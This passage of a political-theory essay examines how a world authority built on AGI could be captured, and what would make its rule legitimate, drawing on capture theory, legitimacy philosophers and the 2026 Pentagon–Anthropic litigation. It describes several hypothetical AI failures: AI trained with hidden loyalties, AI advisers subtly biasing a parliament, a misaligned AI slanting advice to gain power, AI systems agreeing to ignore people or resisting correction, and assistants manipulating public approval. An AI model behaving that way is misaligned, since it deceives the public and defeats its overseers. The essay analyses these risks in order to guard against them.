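The founders could try to make the refusal permanent by building AI systems that protected it from later changes, even by the authority's own leaders. This might stop a tyrant, but the systems would then enforce the constitution themselves, and people could no longer correct a mistake in the systems' idea of legitimacy, so part of the authority would have become a ruling AI. A less drastic plan would allow changes only with the approval of several governments, each with its own inspectors and control of some of the hardware. This would work only while enough of those governments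 stayed independent, and only if nobody had secretly trained the AI to obey someone else.

If an AI ruled the world, people could not expect its copies to refuse its orders, because they would share its goals. Several AI systems of different designs might be a better check if each could block the others' most important decisions. These systems would need separate computers and power supplies, and roughly equal abilities, or the strongest could take control of the rest. They might still agree to ignore people, who would have no vote in that decision unless the systems gave them one.

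## Capture by a narrow group

An authority can keep its elections and courts and still serve only a few people. Suppose a world parliament has 501 members who debate and vote freely. They can't study every bill themselves, so they rely on AI advisers to summarise the evidence and predict each bill's effects. One faction has secretly biased the advisers slightly in its favour. On an evenly balanced question, this raises each member's chance of voting the faction's way from 50 to 55 per cent. If the members decide independently, the faction's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 99 per cent. Each member would still vote against the faction 45 per cent of the time, so none would feel controlled. Nobody could detect the bias from the results alone, because they wouldn't know how the members would have voted on honest advice.

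The faction has captured the parliament because it controls the decisions while the official form stays in place. This differs from corruption, since a member who sells a vote rarely decides anything alone, and the members in this example may all be honest. It also differs from an open coup, which would close the parliament or replace its members, and everyone would know. Capture and tyranny can also occur separately. A dictator who rules openly may be a tyrant without having captured anything, and a faction that wanted only the mining rights to the Moon might capture a parliament and leave most people alone. The faction could become tyrannical later, though, and few people would know whom to blame.

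Capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary influence. Farmers and trade unions lobby parliaments, and members often do what these groups ask. A lobby has captured a parliament only if members can no longer tell when its interests conflict with everyone else's, or could not act on the conflict if they noticed it.

### Why a few tend to end up in control

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire the regulation they want and use it to keep out competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Stigler's explanation was that a small group with a lot at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each have little at stake will not. If a world authority adopted a rule that took a dollar a year from everyone and gave the money to a thousand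 people, each recipient would get about 8 million dollars a year, and few of the people paying would spend even an hour fighting the rule.

The main objection is that industries sometimes lose the regulators they have captured. In 1978 Congress began to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of fares and routes, although most of the big airlines opposed it. Economists, notably Sam Peltzman, revised the theory of capture so that politicians weigh an industry's support against the votes they might lose. In that version a concentrated interest has an advantage but can still be beaten.

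AI could reduce the advantage. A personal assistant that read every new rule would detect the missing dollar and could connect its user with millions of others who had lost one. But it would be no help if it came from the same supplier as the parliament's advisers and had the same bias.

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that every large organisation comes to be run by a few leaders, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. He studied Europe's socialist parties, especially Germany's, which were run this way despite their commitment to democracy. A large party needs full-time officials, who come to know its business better than anyone else and control its newspapers and money. They soon care more about keeping their positions than about the members.

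Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an exception to the iron law of oligarchy in *Union Democracy* (1956). In the American printers' union, two parties competed for office, and members regularly voted out the one in power. The printers had many clubs and strong local branches where an opposition could organise, and a defeated leader could go back to a well-paid trade. One union is enough to show that oligarchy isn't inevitable, though Lipset and his colleagues thought such unions were rare.

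The party officials Michels studied owed much of their power to knowing more than the members did. AI advisers could give every member of a world parliament the same expertise, which ought to weaken the leaders. But if one office maintained all the advisers, whoever ran it would have more influence than any party secretary. Advisers built separately by different groups would be the equivalent of the printers' clubs.

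### Whoever writes the instructions

The earliest opportunity for capture comes when the founders decide what the AI should do. Forethought thinks that in a company project, an AGI that answered to the chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat.

The instructions could favor the founders without looking selfish. "Protect existing property rights" sounds neutral, but if the project had already claimed most of the solar system, this rule would make its owners richer than everyone else combined. This would be capture if the founders claimed that the authority served everyone, rather than an oligarchy in which they openly ruled for their own benefit. People born later might have trouble seeing the difference, since they would learn about the authority from AI systems that followed the same instructions.

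### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic are already in court over who sets the limits on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance.

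In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

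The Pentagon argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations the military may carry out. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty such a supplier creates when its AI is essential to a mission. Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions, but says it should not have to sell Claude for uses it considers unsafe, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also said the Pentagon contradicted itself by banning contractors from using Claude on security grounds while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

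The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. It said Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military installed it, and that the disputed limits were only terms in a contract. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon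 had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials supported the request (Brandi Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, so the September ruling still stood. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear the case.

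The courts looked at different ways a supplier might keep control. The California court was mainly concerned with whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and the appeals court with what training had put into it beforehand. Training matters more for capture, because a model trained to favor its maker could keep doing so for years without further contact. Switching suppliers would not remove this problem, since any developer's training affects what its model will refuse to do. A government would need to be able to inspect every model it bought.

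Either the company that supplies a world authority's AI or the authority's own leaders could capture it. A company that set the limits on the authority's army would have power that no voter had given it. If the leaders could remove every limit except the law, they might have no limits at all, because they would also make the law. Today, governments and AI companies have alternatives. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), and Anthropic can sell to other customers and sue the government. A supplier to a world authority might have no other customer and no independent court to turn to.

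### Insiders

Executives and officials could also capture an authority after its founding. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group might seize a country by using AI in place of human helpers, and identifies three things that would make this more likely.

The most visible way for a narrow group to take control is through AI that is loyal to particular leaders. As a government replaces officials and soldiers with AI, it has to decide whose orders the AI will follow. If the AI follows all orders from the head of government, even illegal ones, that person gains a staff that will never resign or leak information. Leaders can set this up openly and may defend it as ordinary discipline.

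Someone with enough control over an AI system's training might also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it seems to serve the public but really serves its maker. If such systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and it might spread through the army and civil service before anyone noticed. The biased advisers in the world parliament are a mild version of this.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. The leaders of an AI project might have systems far better than any available to outsiders, and use them to plan, persuade or develop weapons. This would be dangerous even if the systems were honest and had no special loyalties, because the leaders could do more than anyone else could detect or resist.

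Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, even when the request comes from the developer's own leaders. Outside experts should test models for hidden loyalties, and developers should record how their senior staff use the most powerful systems. They also want developers to tell outsiders what their systems can do and to share access among several independent groups, so that a parliament or court has AI as good as the executive's. Governments should buy military AI from more than one company.

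Some of these safeguards conflict. Wider access makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, but it gives more people a chance to misuse or steal a dangerous system. A developer could reduce that risk by letting courts and legislators use the AI under supervision without giving them a copy, though whoever supervised them might learn what they were investigating. Tests for hidden loyalties may also miss some, and if the testers relied on an AI with the same hidden loyalty, repeating the tests would not help.

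In a country, the independent groups can include rival companies, opposition parties and foreign allies. A world authority that controlled all advanced AI would have to create such groups itself.

### A dominant member

One powerful member can control an international organisation that officially belongs to all its members. For example, at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, votes depend mainly on each member's financial contribution. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, while Japan and China have about 6 per cent each, although China produces about a sixth of world output. The most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14 per cent, slightly too little to block a decision.

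The United States can therefore also block changes to its own share of the votes. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give emerging economies more votes, but the reform did not take effect until January 2016, because Congress took five years to approve it.

The UN Security Council has 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a resolution. In February 2022 eleven members voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine and three abstained, but Russia's single vote defeated the resolution. Each permanent member can also veto any amendment to the UN Charter, including one that would take away its veto.

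These rules are public, and the members accepted them, so on their own they are a case of open privilege. The IMF's lending provides better evidence of capture. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found that countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council got IMF loans with about 30 per cent fewer conditions. Nothing in the IMF's rules connects its loans to votes at the UN, but its largest shareholders care about those votes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that US aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it joined the council. The extra aid largely disappeared when the country left, so it is unlikely that the countries joining were just those about to get more aid anyway.

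A veto gives less control than a majority, because it can only stop a change. How much less depends on what happens when a change is blocked. At the Security Council, a veto usually means that the UN does nothing. In an authority run by AI, the AI would continue following its existing instructions. A member whose engineers had written most of those instructions would need only a veto to keep control.

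A group that captured the leading member could also capture the whole coalition. In Forethought's scheme, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. If a party with just over half the seats in the American legislature decided how to cast them, it would represent only about 27 per cent of the coalition's votes. A faction that controlled just over half of that party would represent about 14 per cent, and it could still decide every ordinary question. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race would remain internally stable. Its partners would also have good reason to worry about this.

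### The AI itself

The biased advisers in the world parliament might not be serving any human faction. If alignment had failed, they could be slanting their advice to give AI systems more money and authority, and their summaries would look the same to members. This kind of capture might be even harder to detect, because investigators usually look for people who have benefited, and there would be none.

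A human attempt at capture could also end with the AI in charge. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them, and could not easily use other people to control it. The comment accepts that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked, this would be some evidence that alignment had worked. But the AI might have had other reasons to hand over power, and the new ruler would depend on it completely. The alignment failures of 2026 suggest that nobody should take this risk with current methods.

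### Would capture be worse without rivals?

People usually discover capture by comparing one institution with another. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated flights between American states but not within them. By the early 1970s, fares inside California were roughly half those on similar regulated routes, and critics used the difference to show Congress what the board's rules were costing passengers. If the board had controlled every flight in the world, its critics would have had no cheaper fares to use as a comparison.

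Capturing a world authority would also be worth far more than capturing any agency or government, so more people would try. But investigators would have only one institution to watch, and there would be no foreign governments to bribe its officials. A world authority could therefore be harder to capture than an average state today. If it were no harder, and a single authority and each of ten equal states had an independent 10 per cent chance of capture, then on average a tenth of the world's people would live under captured governments in either case. However, the probability that everyone lived under one would be one in ten with the single authority and one in ten billion with the ten states.

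The size of the group in control also matters. Forethought argues that replacing a single ruler with a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while then including the rest of the world multiplies it by only about ten. This is a good reason to worry most about capture by one person if the aim is for many moral views to influence the future. It is less reassuring for the billions left out, because a hundred million people can exploit outsiders as thoroughly as one person can.

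The danger comes from different places in the four scenarios.

| Scenario | At the founding | From inside | By a member state | By the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company project | Executives write the instructions | Very few people to persuade or deceive | The home government may take over | Commercial haste may leave faults |
| National project | The head of government may write them | Secrecy protects insiders | One country already rules | Military haste may leave faults |
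| Coalition project | Members watch one another's drafting | Plotters must deceive several governments | The main danger | Separate inspectors may notice |
| Ruling AI | Designers may hide a loyalty to themselves | Only people who can alter its software | No members | It already decides |

A coalition has the best protection against a small group of insiders, provided each government can have its own experts inspect the systems. If every government relied on the leading member's engineers, the coalition would be little safer than a national project. People would also be more likely to mistake it for fair, because every member would still have a seat and a vote.

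A company-run project is the easiest kind to capture, and its home government might capture it by seizing it to protect the public from the company. If the government acted in a hurry, it would take over AI systems whose loyalties it had not checked, along with many of the people who had trained them.

Capture might be hardest to discover if the ruler is an AI with a hidden loyalty to its designers. People might have agreed to let it rule because they believed it had no favourites, and they would have no human rulers to suspect.

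## What would make its rule legitimate

People who chose an AI ruler without knowing it had a hidden loyalty would accept its rule, but it would have no right to rule them. A pollster could measure acceptance if people felt free to answer, but the right to rule is a moral matter. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) divides this right into two parts. An institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to follow them. The people under the rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of any particular rule. For example, someone who has agreed to a club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule that seems silly.

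Being useful does not by itself give an authority the right to rule. A burglar who stole your savings and invested them well would still have had no right to them. But an authority can be legitimate without being perfectly just. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people disagree too much about justice to support only just institutions, and that making the world more just requires institutions that work.

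An authority can begin legitimately and then lose the right to rule, or begin illegitimately and gain it. Hitler became chancellor of Germany lawfully in January 1933 and made himself a dictator within months. American occupation officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in 1946, but few people would call Japan's government illegitimate today. Japanese voters have been free for decades to elect people who would change the constitution, and they have kept it.

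Most states began in conquest or revolution, so hardly any would be legitimate if legitimacy required a clean start. People can make up for a bad founding if they later gain the power to change what the founders did. An authority built with AI might never give its people that power. If the founders fixed its goals permanently, later generations could neither approve the decision nor undo it, and a bad founding would matter far more than it did in Japan.

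### Five standards

The simplest standard is consent, but hardly anyone has ever explicitly agreed to be governed. John Locke thought that people consent silently by staying in a country. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Hume's objection would be stronger against a world authority, because people living under it could not even hope to move to another state.

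Governments might consent to the authority's rule on behalf of their people. Buchanan and Keohane object that a dictatorship has no right to rule and so cannot pass that right on, and that if every state had to agree, tyrannies could veto any institution. Weak democracies often have little choice about joining, because staying out of the World Trade Organization, for example, would cost them too much. A project that could disarm any country that refused to join would leave them even less choice.

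The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on equality. Institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise, and giving everyone an equal vote is the obvious way to do it. But people's stakes can be very unequal. In a world vote on how far to let the sea rise, the Maldives would have about 0.006 per cent of the voters and might lose the whole country. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that Christiano would have to call a law illegitimate if people with such unequal stakes had equal votes on it. Christiano prefers fair agreements between democratic states. A state can decide not to join such an agreement, which Lefkowitz thinks is the real advantage here, but a region under a world authority could not opt out.

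John Rawls thought that political power is legitimate when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, and can justify its use with reasons that all those citizens can share. A ban on murder easily meets this standard, but a law that rests only on one religion's scripture doesn't, even if most citizens belong to that religion. The difficulty is deciding who counts as reasonable. Rawls had liberal democracies in mind, where most people already accept religious toleration. Worldwide, hundreds of millions of people think the law should follow their faith. If they count as reasonable, there may be no constitution that all reasonable people could endorse. If they don't, the authority would rule a large part of humanity without owing them reasons they could accept.

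Joseph Raz thought of authority as a service. People already have reasons to do many things, such as keeping poison out of a river they share. If they would do these things better by following an agency's orders than by relying on their own judgement, the agency has authority over them. Raz allowed for exceptions, and thought an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the drug-safety rules that bind other people. The usual objection is that an agency could have this authority even if nobody chose it. A foreign government that managed a country's rivers better than the country's own officials did would seem to have authority over those rivers, and an AI that did everything better would seem to have authority over everything. Raz's partial answer is that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Choosing a spouse is probably one. Supporters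 and opponents of rule by AI disagree about whether choosing a government is another.

Buchanan and Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the IMF. The institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, and no feasible alternative should offer much greater benefits. It must also keep to its own procedures and goals. The United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme did badly on this last requirement. It let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under supervision to pay for food, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

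Outsiders often cannot check these things directly, so Buchanan and Keohane add that the institution must give them the information they need to judge it and to challenge its goals. They compare an institution that withholds this information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. They also think officials behave better when many outside groups each hold part of the evidence, because the officials can't tell when someone will combine it.

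This standard depends on outsiders who can investigate the institution and legislatures that can penalise it, but a world authority might control both. An AI that read everything the authority's critics wrote might also predict what they were about to discover. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions without armies, so an authority that could use force against anyone should probably have to meet a stricter standard.

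### Knowing better

An authority run by superintelligent AI could not justify its rule just by claiming to make better decisions. The philosopher David Estlund calls this argument the expert/boss fallacy, because knowing better than someone what they should do doesn't make you their boss. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an operation, for example, still has to get the patient's consent.

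Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds the same distinction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, but did not let them treat its score as determining the sentence. Even if the program predicted better than judges, it would not have had the right to decide how long someone stayed in prison.

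Estlund accepts that some people know more than others, but he argues that no one can justify rule by experts to everybody, because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Superintelligence would weaken this argument on questions of fact, since almost everyone might agree that the AI knew the most about medicine or the climate. It would weaken the argument less on questions such as how much freedom to give up for safety, because there is no agreed way to check the answer.

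Estlund also thinks an emergency can give someone authority over people who haven't consented to it. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. Refusing would be wrong, so Estlund thinks the orders bind the passenger whether he agrees or not. The first AGI project might claim to be in the attendant's position because it alone could stop others from building something that would kill everyone. If that were true, other people might have a duty to cooperate for a time. But the attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends when the ambulances arrive, so an emergency would not entitle the project to run the world afterwards.

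### Founding by a few

Most people would have no say in founding an authority that grew out of an AI project. Erman and Furendal (2023) argue in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction ...* that a "chain of legitimacy" must connect those who make decisions with those affected by them. Citizens authorise a parliament by electing it, and the parliament can then authorise an agency to do particular work. Erman and Furendal compare the European Union's AI Act with Microsoft's internal rules for responsible AI. The principles sound similar, but only the EU's can be traced back, through several steps, to voters.

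A company project would have the same defect however good its principles were. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* (Erman and Furendal) accepts that companies can make AI governance more open and accountable, but says they lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic. A national project in a democracy would have a chain of authority from its own citizens, but an American project's citizens would be only about one in 24 of the world's people. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) warns that control by powerful states and companies could entrench existing global hierarchies.

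Erman and Furendal think an AI could hold a mandate, for example to decide welfare claims under rules a parliament had set, but could not be the highest authority, because the people bound by the rules must decide together what their community is for. One objection is that people could vote to authorise an AI, just as they authorise members of parliament. Erman and Furendal reply that representatives carry out an agenda the people have already set.

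That reply is weak, because parliaments often deal with issues no voter had thought of at the last election. A better reason to treat the cases differently is that voters can remove a parliament. If an AI faced an election every four years and would reliably step down when it lost, the comparison would be much closer. But then the voters would be the highest authority, so the AI would not really be the ruler.

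| Standard | Company project | National project | Coalition project | Ruling AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only owners, staff and customers have agreed to anything | Its own voters, at best | Members, if they were free to refuse | Possible, if people can withdraw it |
| Equality (Christiano) | Votes depend on shares | Equal votes stop at the border | Depends on the weighting, and outsiders have no vote | It may treat all alike, but nobody has a vote |
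| Shared reasons (Rawls) | Profit gives outsiders no reason to obey | Nor does another country's interest | Members must agree on reasons, though outsiders need not share them | People may not be able to follow its reasons |
| Service (Raz) | Possible on matters where it does better | The same, though foreigners may doubt its motives | Members can check the results separately | Could do best, but is hardest to check |
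| Buchanan and Keohane | No democracy has consented | Other democracies would have to consent | Closest, if critics outside it stay free | Critics may depend on AI to check it |

An AI project racing its rivals would have no time to hold a world referendum, so its founders might promise to consult everyone else later. That can take generations. Fifty-five men met in secret in 1787 to write the United States constitution, and women did not win the vote nationwide until 1920. They won it by organising and protesting in a country that depended on their work, whereas an automated world authority would not depend on the work of the people it ruled.

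### A coalition of democracies

If the first AGI project is likely to become a world government, Forethought weakly prefers to have a coalition of democracies in charge rather than all of humanity. Its least controversial reason is that if other countries insisted on a global democracy, the United States might build AGI alone, and the world might end up with something close to autocracy.

Forethought also thinks a global democracy might be little better than a coalition at making the long-term future go well, because most of the beings whose interests matter are future people, animals or digital minds, and neither arrangement would represent them. This may be true, but it has little bearing on who has the right to rule people alive now, since unborn people's inability to vote is no reason to deny Egyptians a vote today.

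The most controversial reason is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. Forethought's evidence is the survey that found 64 per cent support for strongman or military rule across 24 countries, but 31 per cent in the likely members. The figures appear to come from a 2023 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew counted everyone who said it would be good to have military rule, a leader who could ignore parliament and the courts, or both.

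Pew's results do not match Forethought's account of them. Pew gives 31 per cent as the median of all 24 countries, and its analysis contains no figure of 64 per cent. Forethought may have weighted the countries by population. India, where 85 per cent approved, has about two-fifths of the surveyed countries' population, so weighting would raise the average a great deal. If Forethought did this, the 64 per cent figure is due more to India than to any general difference between likely members and everyone else.

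The survey would be poor evidence for Forethought's conclusion even if the figures were right. All 24 countries held contested elections, so it has no data on people who live under dictatorships. India, where approval of an authoritarian system was highest, would presumably qualify for a coalition of democracies. The likely members also have reason to worry about their own voters. In Britain, 47 per cent of people with below-median incomes approved of such a system, as did 38 per cent of Americans under 30. But Pew also asked how to improve democracy, and almost nobody proposed replacing it, so many people who tell a pollster that a strong leader would be good may not want to give up elections.

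People in the excluded countries have a stronger objection. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a democratic government answers to its own citizens but nothing makes it answer to the foreigners its decisions affect. Democracies also tend to be richer than other states, so an institution that answered only to democracies might neglect the world's poorest people. Under a coalition of democracies, an Egyptian with no real say in Egypt's government would also have no say in the world's government.

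Forethought could reply that giving a dictator a vote does nothing for the dictator's subjects, which is a good reason to exclude the government but not the people. The coalition could let people in excluded countries elect delegates directly wherever it could hold a fair vote, and admit any country that met a published standard of democracy. Both steps would reduce existing members' share of the votes, tempting them to keep raising the standard. An outside court could judge applications, but only if the coalition had agreed to obey it before the first country applied.

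Forethought also proposes giving outsiders a large share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. If the coalition fully kept those promises, it would not be ruling the outsiders, so it would need no right to rule them. But if it could still overrule them whenever it chose, it would be dominating them, even if it shared the benefits generously.

### Rost's six tests

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, considers a much more limited case than a ruling AI. He imagines a system far more capable than any human institution, but its constitution confines it to particular tasks, such as checking that states obey a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its authority at regular intervals. Rost expressly excludes world government, and he assumes the AI tries to do its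 job. An AI that ruled everything would have at least as much trouble meeting his tests.

He draws six tests from political theory and AI safety, and tries each on an existing institution before applying it to the AI.

| Test | Existing institution | Problem with a superhuman AI | What it would take to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: does it have the right to decide? | Sentencing software | People can't follow its reasons | New theory |
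| Accountability: does it have to answer for its actions? | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its answers | Perhaps better technology |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | It may be able to resist | Perhaps better technology |
| Non-domination: can people contest what it does? | European Commission | It could always interfere at will | New theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it do only what lower bodies can't? | EU rules that let national parliaments object to draft laws | It does everything better, so it keeps gaining tasks | Better institutions |
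| Resilience: would everything else survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost calls four of the failures structural, meaning they would persist however people built the system. He thinks better institutions might solve two, subsidiarity and resilience. For example, independent judges could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AI systems could check one another. He does not think any institutional design could repair legitimacy or non-domination. When officials dominate people today, reformers can replace them or reduce their powers, but that would not help if the domination came from the difference in ability between people and the AI.

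Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand an AI. Its reasoning might be opaque because nobody has good enough tools to inspect it, which engineers may be able to fix. Or it might be incomprehensible, so that people could not follow the reasoning even if they could see every step. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, since an AI limited to arguments that people understand would lose the advantage that justified using it.

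But people can often check an answer they could never have found. A computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a large number, but anyone with a calculator can check them by multiplying. An AI might similarly discover a vaccine in ways no one could follow and then justify using it with an ordinary clinical trial. Checks like these would satisfy Rawls on many practical questions. They would help much less if the AI said that only a particular change to the world's borders would prevent a war in fifty years, because people couldn't test that quickly.

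Rost also argues that several of these tests would fail together. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still see the inflation rate, question the governor and appoint someone else. If each of three such checks had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a thousand cases. With a superhuman AI, each check depends on whether the overseers can tell how well the AI is doing. If there were a 10 per cent chance that they couldn't, and this made every check fail, all three would fail once in ten cases.

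Rost considers the objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn an AI cleverer than its subjects. He answers that his tests are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. But he defines the gap in ability as "radical" when it is large enough to undermine the checks that work today, so part of his conclusion follows from his definition. It remains open whether a real superintelligence would be that far beyond its overseers, especially if they had trustworthy AI of their own. Rost suggests giving AI authority only where people can judge the results.

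### Approval that the authority creates

All these standards would be harder to apply to a world authority that ran the schools, the news and everyone's AI assistant, because it could change people's opinions of it. If 40 per cent of people supported it at first, and the assistants persuaded 1 per cent of the remaining opponents each month, it would have majority support in 19 months. The assistants could do this without lying, perhaps just by mentioning the authority's successes slightly more often than its failures.

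The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the power itself produced that acceptance. This is clearly right about brainwashing, but schools are a harder case. Democracies teach children that democracy is good, which is partly why most of them grow up believing it. But people in democracies can also read its critics, visit other countries and vote for parties that want something else, so they have kept their belief despite some chances to change their minds. A world authority could remove most of those chances.

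Consent does little to make a ruler legitimate if the ruler manipulated people into giving it. Christiano's standard would not help much, because manipulation could also make people think they saw the authority treating everyone equally when it did not. Raz's standard depends on results rather than approval, but Rost points out that a much more capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge its results. If they judged it by how satisfied they felt, it could make them feel satisfied without improving anything else. The AI might also be the only one able to tell whether a measure still reflected what people valued.

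Buchanan and Keohane's standard is the best suited to an authority that can shape public opinion through AI advisers and news, because it relies on critics the authority does not control. One way to apply it would be to choose a few thousand people at random before each vote on the authority's future and have them use only AI advisers built by independent groups for a year. If they became much more hostile to the authority than everyone else, a likely explanation would be that the authority's own advisers had made other people more favorable to it. The authority might still interfere by influencing the participants' friends or taking over the independent groups. A vote held before the authority controlled anyone's news would be harder to rig, but the voters would not yet know how it ruled.

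An authority could also create its own supporters. If all eight billion humans opposed it, it could make nine billion digital minds that sincerely approved of it, give them the vote, and win an honest referendum without deceiving or threatening anyone. Excluding the new minds would keep humans from being outvoted, but it might deny an equal vote to beings whose interests matter just as much.

### The appeals and disputes of 2026

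In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies asked governments to take more control of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council on 23 September that "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. Both wanted international safeguards and wanted to prevent one company or country from holding all the power of AI, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked the council for a licensing system for the most advanced AI.

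The governments disagreed. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company leaders that the world could not leave the matter to them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced other countries to take sides. A coalition of democracies that left out China would be an obvious example of such a clique, though he did not name Forethought's plan or any other.

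*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. That requirement would exclude rule by an AI, but a dictator with an obedient robot army would meet it, so the declaration does not settle which people should be in charge.

In November, AI companies argued publicly over whether anyone should hand power to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. She quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.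 An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei said it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that people should not trade away "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*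 (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

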